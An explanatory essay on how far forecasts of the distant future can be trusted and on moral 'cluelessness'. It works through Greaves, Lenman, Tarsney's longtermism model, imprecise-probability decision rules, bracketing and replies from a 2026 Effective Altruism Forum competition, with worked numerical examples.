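Many forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers later found two sources for the actual number that disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

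Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if she was 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if she was 90% sure. Words such as "likely" don't solve this, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

It is hard to tell whether a correct forecast was impressive without a baseline. Someone predicted in 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the error was less than 3%. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the increase by about a quarter.

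The forecasts that people remember are also a poor sample. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing predictions that now look prescient and pessimists listing famous failures. A striking success may be one of thousands of guesses, the rest of which have been forgotten.

### Decay or slow change?

On one reading of this evidence, skill decays until a forecaster knows little more than the base rate. Ordinary participants in the Good Judgment Project were near chance after a year, and the border forecasters lost most of their advantage over the base rate between their five-year and 25-year forecasts. If so, an agent should move its distant forecasts towards base rates and pay little for expert advice about them.

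Slow-moving quantities may instead remain predictable for decades. The proliferation experts' results support this, and so do some population forecasts. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Population is easier to predict than elections because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. But this forecast is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how many others failed.

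The two readings are compatible if skill decays at different rates for different subjects, which seems the best explanation of the evidence so far. The council planning a bridge can probably predict the town's population in twenty years better than it can predict which party will govern the town then. But the evidence is too thin to predict how fast skill will decay on a new subject. Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and Tetlock and colleagues could only suggest afterwards that the science behind building a bomb is better understood than the causes of border changes.

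Neither reading settles what happens over centuries. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the 25-year study, describes even those forecasts as medium-term. Nobody has scored a comparable set of forecasts made centuries ahead, and changes that are unlikely over 25 years can become likely over centuries. If the 25-year rates of change stayed constant, the chance that a border in the study would change would rise from 23% over 25 years to 65% over a century and 99% over five centuries. Predicting no change would then usually be wrong. Moving a forecast towards the base rate also helps little without a suitable base rate, and few records cover enough separate centuries to provide one.

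Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their scores. On their projection, border forecasts would be no better than always guessing 50% after about 50 years, while nuclear forecasts would still be better after 100. But always guessing 50% is easy to beat when most of the events are unlikely, and the projection assumes that the next century will resemble the 25 years it was fitted to.

Short-range accuracy also doesn't show whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks. In 1997, proliferation experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% for non-experts, but over a century the figures were 40% and 42%, so preferring the experts would hardly change the long-range estimate. A single nuclear war before 2007 would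 also have reversed the experts' lead, giving them an average Brier score of 0.85 for nuclear war, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The century forecasts can't be scored until 2097 unless a nuclear war happens first.

Most of these questions were also only about what would happen, not what difference an action would make. In eighty years, the council will be able to count the people who cross its bridge, but not observe how the town would have grown without it.

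## Do unforeseeable distant effects cancel out?

A new bridge changes when people cross the river, whom they meet and which children are born, and the council that builds it cannot foresee what those children will do. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that a great many acts have effects like these. He saw this as a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that only the value of an act's consequences makes it right or wrong.

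MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out Lenman's argument. Some acts, such as killing someone or having a child, obviously affect who will exist, and many trivial acts do so indirectly. Such acts have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, so the foreseeable ones are only "a drop in the ocean". Lenman concluded that consequentialism cannot guide people's choices.

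Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how a trivial act can have such effects. Suppose a woman stops on her way home to help an elderly neighbour across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere at slightly different times, which delays or hurries other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is then an effect of the woman's help. Greaves adds that this is a problem for non-consequentialists too, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

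The distant effects of an act may grow rather than fade. If helping someone cross a road changes which child is later conceived, the difference between the two possible children's lives usually matters far more than the help did, and each later generation contains more people whom the act has affected. Some philosophers hoped that such effects would fade. G. E. Moore suggested this in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart later compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond.

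### Why the effects don't add up to zero

The good and bad effects also can't be counted on to balance out. Suppose an act has 10,000 distant effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The total will differ from zero by about 80 on average. With a million effects, it will differ by about 800. The imbalance falls from 0.8% to 0.08% of the number of effects, but the value of an act depends on the total, which tends to move further from zero as the number of effects grows.

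So the woman can't know whether helping her neighbour will turn out for the best. She can still calculate what to expect. Suppose that helping has a certain benefit of 1 and a distant effect drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The expected value is

1 + 0 = 1

but the chance that the total is above zero is only about 50.04%. If she helps, she has almost no more reason to believe that history will go better than that it will go worse, and yet helping has the higher expected value.

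This advantage becomes visible only over a huge number of choices. If people made a million choices like this one, and the distant effects were independent, the chance of a good overall result would be about 84%.

### The reply from indifference

The example assumed that the distant effect has a mean of 0. Greaves defends this by pointing out that every story about a distant effect has a mirror image. Helping the neighbour might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and in exactly the same ways. The woman has no more reason to believe one story than the other, so she should give them equal credence.

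Suppose an agent is deciding whether to help someone, and she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dictator will arise whether she helps or not. If a dictator has a value of −1,000,000, this possibility lowers the expected value of both options by 1,000, so the difference between them stays the same. Fred Feldman argued that expected values are even harder to know than actual ones, because the agent has to estimate the whole expected value of each act. Greaves replies that the agent needs to estimate only the difference, which is unaffected by anything equally likely under both acts.

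Lenman rejected this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose a driver took between one and two hours to travel 60 miles. If every journey time is equally likely, the chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and taking less than an hour and a half means averaging more than 40. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that she averaged more than 40 is 2/3.

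Greaves accepts that the general principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true. She argues that someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely have a credence of 1/2 in heads, and that doctors couldn't draw conclusions from medical trials without some such assumption about what to believe before the trial. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction for most cases.

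Her reply is convincing for the woman and her neighbour. The driver's problem arises because the possibilities can be divided in two natural ways. In the woman's case, any way of dividing the stories in which helping leads to a dictator divides the mirror-image stories in the same way, so the two sides stay equal.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, also denies that high but invisible stakes undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. It adds that consequentialism could still be true even if they did, because what matters does not depend on whether people can reliably track it.

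### When the reasons conflict

Greaves calls the neighbour's case simple cluelessness, because the evidence about distant effects is the same for both options. She thinks the real difficulty is complex cluelessness, which has three conditions:

1. There are reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are also reasons to think that the other option's would.
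3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rated it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may later have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents choose to have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Even if the population grows, there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. The political scientist Emily Clough has raised a different concern, that outside funding for health services might make governments less likely to provide good ones themselves.

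These effects could easily be larger than the benefit to the child. Suppose the benefit is worth 1, and the effects of a larger population are worth either +3 or −3. If the donor's credence that they are good is p, the expected value of donating is

1 + 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 2

Donating is better than not donating if p is above 1/3. It is worth 2.2 if p is 0.7 and −0.8 if p is 0.2. A donor who has read the arguments and still can't say whether 0.2 or 0.7 is more reasonable doesn't know whether to donate.

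The principle of indifference doesn't help the agent. The arguments that the world has too many people concern different things from the arguments that it has too few, so the two sets aren't symmetric, and she needn't have a credence of exactly 1/2 just because both are inconclusive. She could choose a credence and calculate with it. Greaves grants that this may turn out to be the right response, but suspects that it misses something.

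In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis thinks the donor should give a best guess and then investigate further. He distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness by how much a credence would change with more thought. The woman helping her neighbour could study for a thousand years and still have no idea which act is more likely to produce a dictator, so she can reasonably ignore the question. A donor's credence about population growth is fragile, meaning that research could well change it. Since the effects on population may matter more than the number of lives saved, Lewis argues that she should spend more of her effort on them, even though they are harder to study. His argument applies the value of computation, discussed in an earlier section, to a donation.

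He also argues that guesses about such questions are probably better than nothing. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro by the end of 2018. He knew little about the 27 countries and relied mostly on a base rate. No referendum was scheduled. On the questions he answered, the median forecaster's Brier score was about 0.32, in a version where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.5. Lewis concedes that long-run effects are harder to forecast, but he considers this a difference of degree, not of kind. The difference may still be large enough to make the guesses useless. Tetlock's border forecasters lost most of their advantage within 25 years, and the population effects of bed nets could last for centuries.

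### How common is exact symmetry?

Thorstad and Mogensen deny that simple cluelessness is the normal case. If it were, an agent could ignore distant effects in most everyday choices. But someone deciding whether to get up early has some reason to think she will get more done if she does, and a little reason to think her work will influence other people, some of whom may one day hold political power. She can easily list such considerations on both sides, and it would be a "striking coincidence" if they balanced exactly.

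Even the choice to help the neighbour may not be perfectly symmetrical, because a passer-by who sees the woman help may be a little more likely to help someone else, and her walking past has no matching effect. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues more generally that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than Greaves believes. She says complex cluelessness is common in ordinary life, in choices about which job to accept, how much to spend on clothes or whether to give up caffeine.

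When the stakes are large, a tiny departure from symmetry can determine what someone should do. In the dictator example, if helping raises the chance of a dictator from 1,000 in a million to 1,001 in a million, the expected harm rises by 1, which cancels the whole benefit of helping. Thorstad and Mogensen imagine someone who thinks getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a future catastrophe. She should then get up early, unless she thinks staying in bed has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar one, but nobody can tell such small probabilities apart.

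Exact symmetry is indeed rare for an act as a whole, but it can still hold for part of an act's effects. Getting up early changes who meets whom and which children are born, and for most of those changes the mirror-image argument works as well as before. The remaining effects, such as getting more work done, have some predictable tendency, and how much they matter depends on how long they last.

### How long does a predictable effect last?

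*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) presents a model to answer this question. Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on how their acts might affect the far future. The model covers acts meant to put the world into a better state that then persists.

Two kinds of event can end the difference such an act makes. A flood might destroy a bridge, for example, or the town might have built one later anyway. Suppose the chance of such a flood is 0.5% a year and the chance of later construction is 1.5% a year. The combined rate r is then 0.02 a year, and the chance that the bridge still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). After either event, different people will still exist because of the original decision, but the council has no reason to expect them to make the world better or worse.

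If the bridge is worth v a year for as long as it makes a difference, its total expected value is

∫ v × e^(−rt) dt = v / r

where t runs from 0 to infinity. With r = 0.02 this is 50v, and with r = 0.01 it is 100v. The calculation resembles discounting at 1% or 2% a year, but for a different reason. A benefit in eighty years counts as much as one today if it happens, and the council reduces it only because it is less likely to happen.

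The total depends much more strongly on r if the yearly value grows. Tarsney considers a future in which humanity spreads to other stars in all directions at a constant speed. The volume of space it occupies, and roughly the number of people it can support, then grows with the cube of time. If the value in year t is k × t³, the total is

∫ k × t³ × e^(−rt) dt = 6k / r⁴

so reducing r to a tenth multiplies the total by 10,000.

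Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health would save about 333 lives, or roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing extinction risk would slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, he assumed that humanity could raise this chance by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He chose this estimate, which he considers far too pessimistic, to make the test hard for longtermism.

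If humanity stays on Earth and continues to produce about 6 billion years of healthy life annually, each year that the difference lasts is worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 = 0.00012

years of healthy life. It would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the public health spending. In the version with space settlement, people begin spreading in the year 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. These are his results, with the value of the public health spending set at 1:

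| Rate r of events that wipe out the difference | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million years | 1.19 | 449 billion |

The jump from 3.3 to 33,200 is the factor of 10,000. Growth then slows for a while because settlers run out of stars in the Milky Way and have to cross emptier space.

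Reducing the risk of extinction is the better use of the money if r is below about 0.000135 a year with space settlement, or below about 0.000000012 without it. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but not obvious. The second is very demanding, because if humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and take its place, and the yearly chance of that alone could exceed the limit. Under the less pessimistic assumptions that the money raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion and that civilisation produces 100 times as much value a year as it does now, the limit without space settlement rises to 0.006.

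There is little evidence about r. Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 1 in 100, but can't rule out values so small that they hardly matter for 100 trillion years. The value of r depends partly on how often civilisations arise elsewhere, since one of them might settle this part of the universe if humanity disappeared. Plausible estimates of that frequency span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

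### Depending on tiny probabilities

Uncertainty about r raises the expected value of long-lasting effects. Suppose the council thinks r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. A constant benefit v is then worth either 100v or 10,000v, which averages 5,050v. Using the average rate would give only 198v. The average value depends mostly on the lowest rate the council considers plausible.

The effect is much stronger when value grows with the cube of time. Tarsney argues that it would be overconfident to assign less than a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement or, if settlement happens, to r being at most one in a million. Together, these minimum probabilities give a one-in-a-million chance of a result worth 47 million, for an expected value of about 47. This beats public health even if every other possibility contributes nothing.

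He also considers futures in which computers powered by whole stars run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives around each star. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of this, given settlement, raises the expected value to at least 158 billion. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make this scenario irrelevant. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

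He concludes that longtermism survives this test for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, its advantage over public health could depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that anyone should base a decision on such a small chance, but there is no agreed way to make the theory ignore them. With more optimistic estimates, the advantage might depend on chances of about one in 100 million. He also finds some reason to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. At a rate of one event in 100,000 years, for example, 99% of the expected value comes within about a million years.

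All these figures assume that humanity's survival is good on balance. Tarsney considers whether a civilisation might last for a very long time but drift between good and terrible conditions, so that its survival has an expected value close to zero. He doubts this because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. Thorstad and Mogensen used the same reasoning against symmetry. In both cases, it shows that the balance is probably not exact, but not whether the good outweighs the bad. If an agent is wrong about that, a lower r makes the mistake worse, because the harm also lasts longer.

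## How can an agent choose when it cannot say which option is better in the long run?

A donor who can't tell whether a gift will do good or harm in the long run still has to do something with her money. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen that is simple enough to test most of the proposed answers. The donor can fund malaria nets or a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child.

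Her gift may also affect whether the world runs out of resources. If it does, the value for future generations is −100, and if it doesn't, the value is 50. The probability of running out is 0.3 if she pays for the wish. If she pays for nets, the population may grow, which could use up resources or speed up technology. She can't settle on any probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected values are

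nets: 10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

wish: 1 − 100 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.7 = 6

The nets are better if p is below 0.36 and worse if it is above. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3, which must be a slip. With that range the nets could never be better than the wish for future generations, and their argument needs this to be an open question.)

### Going with a best guess

The donor could pick a probability. In a 2012 book on climate change, the philosopher John Broome advised people to keep using expected value and do their best with the probabilities. If she picks 0.35, the nets are worth 7.5 and she buys them, but if she picks 0.37, they are worth 4.5 and she pays for the wish. Thorstad and Mogensen object that the choice would then depend on a whim, because people can't tell such similar probabilities apart, especially tiny ones.

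An agent might avoid the tiny probabilities by treating them as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this with a gamble. Someone with 1,000 days to live can give up 999 of them to toss a coin until it lands heads, up to a limit of 1,000 tosses. If that takes n tosses, she gains 2ⁿ days. The expected gain is 1,001 days, so she should accept if she maximises expected lifespan, but she would have a 7/8 chance of dying within ten days. Thorstad and Mogensen reply that nobody knows where to put the cut-off, or on which side of it the remote effects of getting up early would fall. Monton's reason for ignoring small chances, that the gamble will probably ruin the person's life, also does not apply to getting up early or sleeping in.

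Lewis would reply that even a poor guess is probably better than none. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes this in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026). He points out that nobody has direct evidence that guesses about an act's total consequences tend to be right. Success with short-range forecasts is some evidence, but people's guesses may also reflect which possibilities they find interesting. Lewis would accept a guess only slightly better than chance, but the donor still needs some reason to think her guess is that good.

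### Using a range of probabilities

She could instead admit that she has no single value for p. Theories of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that fit her evidence. The nets are then worth anything from −60 to 30, and she needs a rule for comparing that range with 6. Thorstad and Mogensen find a fault in each of the rules they consider.

Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one function in the set. Both the nets and the wish pass. Unfortunately, burning the money might pass too. Suppose the long-run effects of burning it are just as hard to trace, so the probability of running out of resources is again anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. On a function that gives 0.2 if she burns the money and 0.5 if she buys nets, burning it is worth 20, the wish 6 and the nets −15, so the rule permits burning it.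 In Thorstad and Mogensen's own example, the rule permits someone either to go to work or to spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park.

Under the conservative rule, an option is permissible only if every function ranks it best, so the donor may choose neither the nets nor the wish. Supervaluationists avoid both results by counting an option as definitely permissible only if all the functions agree, and definitely impermissible only if none supports it. But on their view nearly every act, including poisoning pigeons, is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible.

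The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of an option's highest and lowest expected values, with weights that the agent chooses. With equal weights, the nets score

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−60) = −15

and she pays for the wish. If she puts more than 73% of the weight on the highest value, she buys the nets. The rule ignores everything between the extremes. If all her functions except one put p below 0.25, and the exception put it at 0.8, the nets would still score −15, even though almost every function favoured them. For the distant future, the extremes are things like astronomical suffering and flourishing across the galaxy.

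Kollin and colleagues reply that these are faults in the rules for choosing, and that a set of functions may still describe the donor's uncertainty correctly. Their rule, maximality, excludes an option only if another is at least as good on every function and better on some. The reply is fair, but maximality permits both donations, so it does not help the donor choose. The ends of her range may also be as arbitrary as a single guess, since she has no clear reason to stop at 0.8 instead of 0.75.

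### Choosing a way to decide

Thorstad and Mogensen think it is easier to say how an agent should make up its mind than which act it should choose. They offer three cases:

- Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and compare many options. She should use detailed models of the long-term effects of projects that aim at the far future, and compare these projects with work on global health and poverty.
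- Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organisation decide, if possible. Otherwise she should do a quicker version of the same comparison, with simpler models.
- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and choose quickly, considering only the short term.

Much of their case rests on the effort that deciding takes. A better decision about a billion dollars can justify years of research, while a better decision about getting up can't justify even an hour. They also defend heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information. For example, someone who recognises only one of two tennis players can predict the winner quite well by picking that player. Extra information can make predictions worse, as when someone estimating how many miles a car will last adds the driver's weight to the calculation. Models of the far future need many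 inputs and assumptions, such as the speed of space travel and the density of nearby planets, and nobody has observed results to test them against.

Thorstad and Mogensen judge a decision procedure separately from the act it leads to, as Thorstad does in his later account of deliberation. A man who buys the right shares because voices in his head told him to has made a good choice by a bad procedure. Conversely, a man facing an armed robber might do best to make himself temporarily mad, because threats would then be useless against him. They conclude that an agent can know how it should decide without knowing which act is best.

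DiGiovanni objects that an agent has no reason to think an act has better consequences just because a heuristic favours it, unless she has grounds for believing that the heuristic tracks those consequences. Researchers have checked the tennis rule against match results, but nobody can check a rule such as "ignore the far future when getting up" against the far future. The lack of test results therefore counts against heuristics as well as detailed models. Thorstad and Mogensen explain why nobody needs to model the next century before an everyday decision such as getting up. They help less with the donor, who may have plenty of time and still not know how to weigh what she has read.

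### Plans that work in many futures

Engineers and policy analysts face a milder form of this problem when they plan reservoirs, sea walls and other works that last for decades. They speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on a model of the future or on its probabilities. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a method for such cases that is now known as robust decision-making. Analysts run a plan through many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again.

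They often compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result that any of the plans would have had in the same future. Suppose a council has three designs for its bridge:

| Design | Town shrinks | Town stays the same | Town grows | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | −20 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Narrow | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Narrow, with foundations for widening | 5 | 38 | 85 | 15 |

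In each of these futures, the bridge with extra foundations is almost as good as the best design. The council can choose it without agreeing on how likely the town is to grow, and can widen it later if traffic increases.

This works only for futures that somebody has put into the model, and a traffic model doesn't include the children who will be born because of the bridge. Adding extreme futures doesn't help, because if each design has some future in which it alone leads to an enormous disaster, all three have about the same largest regret. Extreme futures defeat maximin for much the same reason. Robust decision-making suits a council planning for the next eighty years better than a donor who wants to count every effect of her gift.

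### Setting aside the effects one can't compare

Many people would tell the donor to buy the nets because she knows they help a child, and to ignore the effects on future generations. Kollin and colleagues turned this intuition into a theory called bracketing, which sets aside an effect only if the agent is clueless about it. Unlike discounting, it does not reduce the value of an effect for being distant.

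The bottom-up version considers each beneficiary separately. In the donor's case there are three, if future generations count as one:

- For the child at risk of malaria, the nets are worth 10 and the wish 0.
- For the sick child, the nets are worth 0 and the wish 1.
- For future generations, the nets are worth between −70 and 20 and the wish 5.

The agent can't say which option is better for future generations, so she sets aside the effects on them. For the two children together, the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so she buys the nets.

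Kollin and colleagues reject this version because it can lead someone to choose an option that is certain to produce a worse total. Suppose that an agent has no idea how likely some event is, and that its two options would bring Ann, Ben and Cal these benefits:

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 |

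Option B produces 20 in total whatever happens, and option A only 11. But the agent can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so it ignores them both and picks A because it is better for Ann. In the top-down version, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, the agent looks for the largest groups whose total benefit it can compare across the options. Here that is all three people, so it picks B. In the donor's case the largest such group is the two children, so she still buys the nets.

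A winning essay in a 2026 competition on cluelessness defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people, and only Ann has a definite complaint if the agent chooses B. In a reply published in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, 2026), a judge gives the name Twiggy to whoever would receive the 20 under option B. Option A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the result depends on how one picks out the people.

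Both versions can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three options affect two people:

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| B | 1 and 20 | 1 and 2 |
| C | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |

The agent can't tell whether A or B is better for the second person, so it picks A, which is better for the first. It picks B over C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the second person by 8 or 10, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so the agent picks C over A.

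Someone could exploit this. Suppose the agent has A and will receive three offers in turn: to swap it for a slightly worse version of A, then for B, then for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. If it still had A then, it would swap it for C, so at the second offer it would take B instead. Its first choice is therefore between B and the worse version of A, and it takes the worse version, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first removing any plan that has a lower total than another available plan on every probability function. This removes the worse version of A, because C has a higher total on every function. Only B and C remain, and bracketing favours B. They aren't confident that this is the right extension, particularly when an agent could gather information that would change which effects it can compare.

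A deeper objection is that two options aren't equal just because an agent can't compare them, so reasons on one side don't settle the choice as they would in a tie. The philosopher Brian Hedden has raised this objection to a similar principle. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes the view of reasons they dispute. They admit that they still have to justify their own view, and their defense is that it gives the intuitive answer in cases like the donor's.

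Bracketing may not let the donor set aside the far future if each future person counts separately. The nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, as one judge of the competition noted, and nobody knows how these effects balance. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting benefits by region of space and time instead of by person. That might let the donor set aside the distant regions, but it is hard to see why a region should matter morally.

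### Suspending judgement

DiGiovanni argues that an agent who cares equally about everyone has no justification, on that basis, for preferring any act to any other. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act on these grounds, an agent must in some sense expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign that act the higher expected value.
2. If its understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, it has no grounds for expecting the value to be higher, lower or equal.
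3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any act is that coarse, because they are unaware of so many possibilities.

Kollin and colleagues give examples of how attempts to improve the far future could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and studying new germs to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. DiGiovanni thinks there are probably more such reversals that nobody has discovered. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since the donor could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

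One reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a possible effect should change what an agent expects of the effects it hasn't discovered, so they would no longer cancel out. Richard Ngo replies that people are also unaware of many possibilities in ordinary decisions, yet aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference between the two cases is one of degree. He says an agent should suspend judgement when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is reasonable, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary, and the third premise depends on the answer.

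The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible, held the 2026 competition to find better replies. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. The competition drew 76 essays, but the judges didn't award this prize and said their minds had not significantly changed. The judges were expert but hardly neutral, since they were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, one of the creators of bracketing.

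One winning essay accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still justify some preferences. Suppose an agent can't assign any probability to an event. Act A pays 10 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, act B pays 10 if it doesn't and nothing otherwise, and act C pays 4 either way. Whatever the probability of the event, either A or B is worth at least 5, so C is never best. Neither A nor B is better than C at every probability, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is, because the toss is worth 5 whatever the probability. The agent is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to C.

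A judge called this a neat argument but doubted that people could identify such acts in practice. The essay also recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one function. The judge replied that this is very weak support, since the same act may look terrible on another function. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function, but on another it might be much worse than leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development.

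Magnus Vinding's essay, which shared second place, criticises maximality for being all or nothing, since a single dissenting function can remove a verdict that all the others support. He proposes measuring how far one option is preferable to another:

difference between the midpoints of their ranges / sum of the half-widths

The value of the nets ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45. The wish is worth exactly 6, which is 21 above that midpoint, so it is preferable to a degree of 21/45, or about 0.47. If research lowered the top of the donor's range for p from 0.8 to 0.4, the nets would become preferable to a degree of 0.6. Under maximality, both options would be permissible before and after the research.

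A judge objected that the edges of anyone's set of functions are "hopelessly fuzzy". This matters for the donor because the measure slightly favours the nets if the top of her range is 0.5, but favours the wish if the top is 0.6.

In a 2026 model, the economist Peter Hammond represents unawareness over time with decision trees that grow unpredictably. An ordinary decision tree contains every later choice and event from the start, but in a growing tree new ones can appear later. For example, a council that has compared only a bridge and a ferry may find ten years later that it could build a tunnel. The council can't assign a probability to an option it has never thought of, but it may know that past projects often met with surprises, which is some reason to prefer a plan it can change.

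### Acting in order to learn

An agent may also become less clueless by trying things. *The Learning Trap*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 as a competition entry, tests this idea with simulations. The poster, dan.pandori, disclosed that Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote all the text and code. The poster chose this line of criticism from several the model proposed, and reproduced the results.

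In the first simulation, agents could try any of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or do nothing. They had 500 turns and received imprecise feedback on each project they tried. An agent with imprecise probabilities that tried a project only if it looked good under every probability function in its set never tried one in 300 runs, so it never learned anything. Another agent with the same beliefs chose at random among the options it couldn't rule out and gained about 670 on average, as much as an agent with precise probabilities. But in a separate simulation of single choices with no feedback, going with a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

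The essay then compares staying in a familiar area of work with exploring an unfamiliar one. The familiar area yields 1 per turn for T turns. The unfamiliar one is favourable with probability p, in which case it yields g per turn. Otherwise the agent loses one turn and suffers a single harm of c before returning to the familiar area. Exploring is better when

p × g × T + (1 − p) × (T − 1 − c) > T

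With g = 2 and c = 50, exploring is better if p is above 0.34 when there are 100 turns, and above 0.09 when there are 500. An agent that can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should explore if it has 500 turns, even without a best guess for p, because exploring is better on every function in its set. With 100 turns, exploring is better on some of those functions and worse on others.

DiGiovanni replied on the forum that he had never claimed an agent should default to doing nothing. He thinks it has no impartial reason to favour either acting or not acting. He added that the agent would have to discover every consideration that could reverse its conclusion, not just some new ones. That might take a very long time, and nobody knows how many turns there will be. If the number could be anywhere from 100 to 500, an agent with the same range for p can't say whether to explore. The poster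 answered that the two of them disagree mainly about how much people can learn, which is a question of fact.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If c is 50,000 instead of 50, an agent with 500 turns should explore only if p is above 0.99. To explore whenever p is at least 0.15, it would need more than 283,000 turns.
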